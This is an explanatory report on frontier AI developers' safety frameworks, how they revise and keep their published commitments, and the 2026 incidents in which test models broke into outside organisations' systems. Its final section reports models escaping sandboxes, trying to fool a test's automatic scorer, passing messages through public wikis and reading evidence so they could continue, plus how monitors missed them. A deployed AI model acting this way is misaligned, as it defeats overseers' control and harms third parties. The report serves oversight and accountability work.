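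The scores are low partly because developers leave themselves a lot of discretion. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Google DeepMind, for example, could hardly break its written commitment that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

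Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is stronger evidence than the low scores that frameworks could be clearer, because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap was widest for governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, where copying the best promises would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

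The exact ranking deserves less weight. The criteria measure whether a promise exists, not whether it is good, so a developer could score well with a danger threshold set far too high. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The study put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covered a wider range of safety practices.

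Scores like these also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

### How developers describe their own revisions

When a developer revises its framework, it usually publishes an account of what changed, such as a list at the back or a blog post. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of the change a reader could learn from that account. Zhu collected 43 files covering the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and traced commitments through twelve revisions. Each of the resulting 710 entries compares a commitment in one version with its counterpart in the next or records that it has none.

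Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording at the same strength didn't count. Zhu classed a material change as announced if a reader could tell from the developer's account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its class, but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu classed all other material changes as silent.

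| Change | What the developer's account contained | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may now release a high-risk model if it can reduce the risk enough; before, it would not release one | The old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft will review its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
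| Google DeepMind removed "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A statement that it had "sharpened" its definitions | Partially announced |
| OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside testing | Nothing | Silent |

Zhu calculated two rates. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partially announced and *S* the number that were silent, then

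strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a vague mention as no better than silence, and the lenient rate treats it as good enough.

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its framework between December 2023 and April 2025. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24% (10 of 42). OpenAI published a list of twelve changes and was fairly frank about some of them. For instance, it disclosed that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

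Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

These rates exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Including them would have lowered the overall rates, because a redline leaves nothing out. Zhu checked one of the five and found only five material changes, so the effect would be small if the others were similar.

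### Were the changes mostly for the worse?

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across all twelve revisions, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and without them the share falls to 70%. The 75% also leaves out about 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. Developers therefore mostly loosened the promises they already had, but whether their frameworks as a whole became weaker depends on how much the new promises are worth.

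Weakenings were also harder to spot, because developers mentioned them about as often as strengthenings but were more likely to do so vaguely. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%.

The gap between 70% and 52% is statistically significant on a test that treats every change as independent. The changes aren't independent, because the same company wrote all the changes in each revision and the account of them. Zhu avoids relying on that test elsewhere for this reason. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, though barely in some, and OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings to compare.

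Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that staff who write a list of changes may record the themes they had in mind and overlook changes to individual commitments within each theme. This would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why unfavourable ones are left out more often. The second is that organisations present themselves to outsiders as better than their conduct warrants, which would explain that difference. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since staff may have been keener to write about new ideas than about old promises.

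The larger worry is how Zhu coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and later re-examined the 249 whose codes conflicted with further runs of the model. During that re-examination, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because the models and Zhu differed on which changes were fully announced and which only partially. Zhu was the only human coder, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose own framework was in the study.

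The strict rate therefore looks fairly reliable, at least for these eight revisions, while the lenient rate looks much less reliable. Both rates also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The comparison can't show whether the law made disclosure better or worse, because the groups are too small and contain different companies making different kinds of changes. It does show that, with the law in force, readers of the developers' accounts could still miss most material changes.

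### Reasons for a change and lists of changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying its framework, and the EU Code calls for an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the developer to list each change. Microsoft's line about its "update cadence", for example, cites regulators' expectations as the reason, but a reader can't tell from it that Microsoft now promises to review the framework half as often. A list would have shown this as "Framework review: at least every 12 months, previously every 6 (weaker)".

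A developer can also publish a long explanation that lists few of its changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision had more than 14,000 words and explained in detail why the company had loosened promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did. But on the strict reading, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions, the share of silent changes on the strict reading tended to be lower when the account had more separate items, and had little to do with the account's word count. Eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern.

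Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. Zhu thinks a redline, a copy with the edits marked, would satisfy this and would take almost no work to make. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned. However, the redline also marked unimportant edits. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic never said whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

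Anybody with both versions of a document can compare them by computer in seconds without the developer's help, which makes silent revision less harmful than it sounds. But somebody still has to work out which edits matter, and this took Zhu a lot of effort. Outsiders also need the old version. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate document that it wrote to comply with the new laws, so nobody without a copy can check its list of changes to that document. Developers have also replaced nine framework files without changing the version label. Most of those edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. People who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could therefore have copies containing different commitments.

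### When a developer has good reason to withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full set of questions from a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts blacked out. Such an example would have helped readers of the Claude 4 system card, who couldn't tell whether Anthropic's private test of 33 questions on biological weapons required the model to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

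Even a single number can help an attacker. If a developer reveals that its filters miss 1% of forbidden requests, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker knows that about 69 attempts will give even odds of getting through at least once. The attacker could learn much the same by trying, though, and customers and regulators need the rate more than attackers do.

The case for secrecy is stronger for models that a developer uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) looks at models that do sensitive jobs such as writing training code or generating training data. Details about how a developer monitors these models could help thieves, or a model with bad goals, evade the monitoring. Disclosing the share of computing power devoted to internal use could reveal the developer's research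 strategy and push competitors to speed up.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive facts, and giving the details to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. They would start with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
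- what safeguards it has in place
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last of these requires a number. A developer could answer the second and third with a sentence like the first one in the GPT-Live card, so they would be more useful if they included a threshold or a test result.

Companies also worry about their reputations, and Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't completely remove this risk. But embarrassment is a much worse reason for secrecy than security, because fear of a bad reaction is one of the main ways publishing safety data is supposed to change what companies do. Outsiders may struggle to tell which reason a company has, since it can describe either as a security concern.

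The six checks help here because security and trade secrets mostly justify withholding parts of the method. A developer can usually keep its test questions and monitoring software private and still publish how often the model failed, what limit it had set, how the last model did and what it will do next. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer gets credit for the parts it withholds if an independent party has vouched for them. Independent reviewers can also find problems the developer missed. In 2026, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

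## Whether developers keep to the safety thresholds they publish

A capability threshold is the most specific thing a developer publishes about its own future conduct, because it tells readers in advance which result would make the developer act. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every safety framework METR studied in 2024 used such thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold or comes close to it, the developer can respond in four ways:

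- **Compliance:** it does what it promised.
- **Reinterpretation:** it leaves the promise as it is but argues that the promise doesn't cover this case.
- **Tuning to the number:** it gets the score onto the right side of the limit, by training for the test or changing it, without necessarily fixing the underlying behaviour.
- **Rewriting:** it changes the promise.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four disputes between August 2025 and February 2026 over whether developers kept their safety commitments. It describes them from the viewpoint of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that looks for broken promises, so these cases can't show how often developers keep their promises.

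### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025) made the clearest promise of the four in its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025. It required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition for deploying a model. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions. The tester pressures the model to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

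Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI compared this with its earlier model Grok 4's rate but didn't mention its own limit. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card, xAI explained that it had run the general tests because customers could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

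The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had exceeded its own limit without directly acknowledging it. The limit had no exception for coding models, but the framework's last section allowed that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks shown by one benchmark. xAI could have used that clause but apparently didn't. It certainly released a model that failed its only numerical test for loss of control, but it could still argue that the framework as a whole permitted the release.

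| Model | Model card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Regraded MASK |

Like the coding model, Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first, a mode that xAI offered for quick, cheap tasks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 63% in this mode. Telling the model to be truthful reduced this only to 54%. xAI had written in its framework that it gives its models such an instruction, but according to the card's results section, the deployed version of Grok 4 Fast didn't have one.

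xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) put the next model just under the limit, at 49% with reasoning. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the card gives it as a dishonesty rate.) With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate may have been above 50%. The score would look the same whether xAI had trained the model until it passed or had simply been lucky. xAI did train Grok 4.1 to be honest, but a limit on dishonesty ought to encourage that. And both of the model's rates were still worse than Grok 4's 43%.

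The larger fall came with Grok 4.20. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI penalised harmful tendencies during training, partly in environments it had built to provoke them. This training might make a model more honest in general, or only on questions like those in the test. The model also improved on some related measures, such as how often it went along with users' delusions. But two measures with no published limit got worse. The model carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in a test of AI agents, up from 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, and attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts, up from 5%. xAI may have run these tests under different conditions, so the results are only weak evidence that the limit led xAI to concentrate on the one measure it covered.

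By then the limit had legal force, because xAI (2025) had kept it in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced that framework with one that has no MASK limit or numerical replacement for it. The new framework also omits the earlier limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". Zhu counted 44 material changes in this revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

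For its latest scores, xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, changed how it grades MASK so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.9% under the new grading, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The change is reasonable, since a model playing a dishonest character isn't trying to deceive anyone. But SpaceXAI didn't report the score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading.

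Keeping to the limit also probably would not have made anyone much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model works against the people meant to control it. The limit also seems too loose, since a model could lie about half the time under pressure and still meet it.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

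OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in the introduction to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was activating the associated safeguards.

OpenAI did activate safeguards against misuse, which make it harder for criminals to hack with the model. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as trying to sabotage research while working inside the company. Much further into the card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy,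 the ability to work independently over long periods.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

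OpenAI conceded in its system card that a reader could take its framework to require the safeguards, and that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and so didn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for them. If that reading is right, OpenAI didn't comply with its framework.

It is harder to say whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had no robust test for it. The card reports that US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, and that OpenAI took the results of its own hacking exercises as a sign that this autonomy had improved. But it also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

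OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive proof that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but treated the lack of evidence for it as a reason not to require safeguards. The narrower reading of the rule is sensible in principle, since a model that can't work alone for long would be less able to carry out a plan against its developer. But OpenAI announced this reading in the same document as the result that triggered the rule, which makes it less convincing.

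### Google's Deep Think update

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

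When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which would mean that users had access to a frontier model for a week while the only published evaluations were of its predecessor.

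This is plausible, but nobody outside Google has shown it. The comparison of scores also exaggerates the change, because Deep Think uses more computing power on each question than Gemini 3 Pro does. The earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Still, the promise depended on performance, not on the underlying model, and it seems to have been meant for large jumps in reasoning.

In the passage Gallagher quotes, Google commits to evaluating the model but not to publishing the results at launch. Google may have kept this promise if it ran the additional tests it mentioned, but the public can't check because Google released no results from those tests with the update.

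### Anthropic's two documents

For years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strictest framework of any frontier developer. Its central promise was that Anthropic would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability without the specified safeguards in place.

When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it instead of using this policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The law therefore applied to the vaguer document, while the detailed promises remained voluntary. Anthropic presented the older policy as its own view of best practice, which could go beyond legal requirements. In February 2026, it published version 3.0 of that policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Of the 86 material changes Zhu traced in this revision, 56 weakened, removed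 or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were new.

Gallagher sees this as the most important of the four cases because it exposes a gap in SB 53, which a company can satisfy by writing a framework that is easy to follow. Still, the promise to pause might not have survived even if Anthropic had used its stricter policy for compliance. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so Anthropic would have faced penalties for breaking the promise while it was in force, but not for withdrawing it first. However, Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework, which may have made those commitments easier to enforce.

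No public evidence shows that Anthropic crossed one of its thresholds and then failed to pause, but the company changed its promise to pause before anyone could show a violation.

### Karnofsky's case for revising the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the change by writing that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a different reason, telling TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

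Karnofsky argues that an expensive promise can bias the measurement that triggers it. Suppose tests leave staff thinking there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means adding a $20 million filter, the company can afford to assume that it has. If it means stopping for six months and losing $5 billion, everyone has a strong reason, even without lying, to doubt the test, commission another one, and keep looking until something suggests that the model is safe. A duty to disclose can similarly discourage testing, but an expensive promise affects how a company interprets its results as well as which tests it runs.

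If the company was never going to stop, dropping the promise has benefits. Readers learn the company's actual policy, and evaluators can report that a model is dangerous without starting a fight over the company's future. The company also avoids breaking its word during an emergency, which would discredit its other promises.

But a company can use this argument to escape any promise that becomes expensive, and those are the only promises that constrain it. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies containing such promises "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate a company that let safety promises cut into its returns. Outsiders also can't tell whether a promise was impossible for anyone to keep or whether the company could have kept it at great expense.

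Honestly revising a threshold seems better than pretending that a model is under it, because revision at least lets customers and legislators respond to the real policy. But revising it is better than keeping the promise only if the promise was a bad one. The change would also look more convincing if it had come with evidence of the benefit Karnofsky described, such as Anthropic declaring dangerous capabilities sooner, or on weaker evidence, than it did under the old policy.

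### Thresholds that led to costly safeguards

Developers have also kept some demanding commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. An early research version of the classifiers had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. Anthropic tied the decision directly to its published threshold and hadn't applied the full set of protections to earlier models, so the threshold probably influenced at least the timing.

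Even in this case, Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply. About a week before the release, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection of the weights against sophisticated insiders.

GPT-5.3-Codex is also a counter-example, despite the dispute about misalignment. To meet its promise on misuse, OpenAI monitored conversations automatically, tracked suspicious accounts, and made frequent users of the riskiest functions verify their identity. It sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model and paid for 3,526 hours of attacks on its monitoring system. Fortune (2026) quoted the company calling this its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date".

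Some of these safeguards must have annoyed legitimate customers. On a deliberately difficult test set, only about a quarter of the model responses that the monitor flagged were dangerous or high-risk. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a detailed review of the release, called it odd that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted its rival product. OpenAI later extended its approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with High-level cyber protections.

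The safeguards were far from perfect. Outside testers hired to break the monitor found six methods that worked on every dangerous request they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop an attack that succeeded on 78% of requests when it could make up to 200 attempts. So OpenAI complied with its own standard, but a determined attacker could still get through. (A High rating also has some commercial value, because it advertises how capable the model is.)

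In these examples, developers kept to the thresholds that required them to release a model with extra protection, but missed or withdrew those that would have stopped a release or a whole line of development. This suggests that developers are more likely to keep to a threshold if it requires a safeguard they have already started building.

### What the published text made visible

| Response | Examples | What outsiders could see | What they couldn't see |
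|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | ASL-3 protections; OpenAI's misuse safeguards | Which safeguards the developer added and, for OpenAI, how testers beat them | OpenAI's full internal report on its safeguards |
| Reinterpretation | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards; arguably Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think | The promise, and conduct that seemed not to match it | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy; what Google tested |
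| Tuning to the number | Possibly xAI's later MASK scores | That the score fell and the test changed | The new models' scores on the old test |
| Rewriting | xAI's June 2026 framework; Anthropic's version 3.0 | The old and new promises | Why xAI dropped its limit |

The published text was most useful to critics of xAI. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see the problem, without legal expertise or inside information. Critics of OpenAI had to interpret its framework and judge a capability that the company itself couldn't measure well. Critics of Google had to ask its press office what it had tested and trust the answer.

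Tuning a model to the test is the hardest response to detect, because a real safety improvement would also improve the score. Publishing results from both the old and the new test would make the change easier to judge, as with OpenAI's figures on users in distress.

Publishing a precise limit also made xAI easier to criticize. The numerical limit was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but critics could point to a clear violation of it, whereas Google's broader wording left it debatable whether Google had broken its commitment. There is no evidence that xAI removed the number because of this criticism, but critics will find it much harder to show that a model fails the new standard of "acceptable" risk.

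## What changed after AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during tests. OpenAI told the public, although no law required it to. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

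Each of these announcements concerns a particular event, so they are more like the imminent-danger notices that mining companies must file than like system cards. They are also unusually good evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct, because OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts of what their staff knew and did. Readers can use these accounts to compare the companies' behaviour before and after the news came out.

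Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed a break-in to an autonomous AI agent, but the company didn't know which model had powered it. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July and published a preliminary account the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI said that day that it would publish a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI added to its account on 28 and 29 July. Its full report came out on 26 August, alongside a 91-page outside investigation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue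 AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Organisation | When it found out | When it went public | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Week of 13 July | 16 July | It detected the break-in itself |
| OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | It linked its models to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced |
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July | It searched its old tests because of OpenAI's announcement |
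| Meta | Unclear | 5 August | The Information reported the break-in earlier that day |
| Google | July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked about the break-ins |

### What prompted the other companies

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review in response to the OpenAI incident. The review started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

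A competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to discover failures that it had missed for months. Anthropic learned that a certain kind of failure was possible and checked for it. Shame played no part, at least at first, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about its failures. Representative Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic might have found them eventually, but it has said that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

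Because Anthropic rushed to publish, its first search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing files for METR, it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they thought their targets were simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had been interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue. A reader of only the first account might have thought that properly sealing the test environment would solve the whole problem.

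It is less clear how Meta discovered its incident. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's incidents also happened in Irregular's test environments, and Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Irregular may have reviewed its work for other clients. The News reported that The Information had published the story, citing unnamed sources, earlier on the day of Meta's announcement, which probably explains the timing.

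Google waited longest to disclose. It had known since July about three break-ins during Irregular's tests in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in software developer Simon Willison's running log of these incidents (Willison, 2026). Google said it hadn't considered the break-ins worth disclosing because its model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

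Outsiders couldn't tell from Google's silence whether it had incidents to disclose, although in theory the silence should have revealed this once three rivals had disclosed theirs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had no incidents. Google and Meta did have incidents, and it took journalists to make them public.

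### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI described its changes in two posts in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main ones were:

- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
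- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It began to require automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Its existing monitors hadn't covered the tests behind the incident.
- If the monitoring system raises a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
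- It started writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test environments. Some of these changes are burdensome. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and a company that pauses training gives its competitors time to catch up. Disclosure should rarely prompt changes this burdensome, so if disclosure caused them, this would be the best example so far of published safety information slowing a frontier developer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks.

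Anthropic made similar changes. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. It also asked outside testers who work with unreleased models that lack the usual cyber safeguards to verify that their environments are sealed and to monitor every run.

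Anthropic appears to have used the content of OpenAI's disclosure as well as reacting to the news. Anthropic's models had reached the internet because somebody left a connection open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's account showed it should also make its test environments harder to break out of. Its own incidents hadn't exposed that weakness.

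Much of the paused work soon restarted. By 31 August, Anthropic was running its cybersecurity tests again and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI had said by early September that some of its work had resumed under stronger controls while the rest remained paused. OpenAI had also slowed the release of its Astra model, but that delay lasted a few months at most, since Anthropic published results comparing its own new model with GPT-6 Astra on 9 November. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced whether its largest run has gone ahead.

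Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees they will.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the delay does not belong on this list.

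### What outsiders could check

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

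Wijk and colleagues' access allowed them to correct the public record. In July OpenAI had written that its models were trying to get the answers to a test. The researchers found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

But the investigation didn't cover what OpenAI did about the problem. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) said the investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings about the incident, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the new rules are in force and work.

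OpenAI reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. Anthropic ran a comparable check and reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, one of its other monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything the model touched as not real.

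Outside investigators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues, to their credit, disclosed that they worried about discouraging companies from letting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its agreement with Anthropic, which runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information, goes further than its agreement with OpenAI.

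Other outsiders found activity that OpenAI hadn't made public. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages and had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Willison records that the Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found more activity. OpenAI may not have known about all of this. On 28 July it had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, which could have been true even if it left out many less severe incidents.

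OpenAI was also still adding safeguards in the autumn. In October, its chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring since a breach involving Medicare, so that staff could immediately stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't.

### Would OpenAI have changed anyway?

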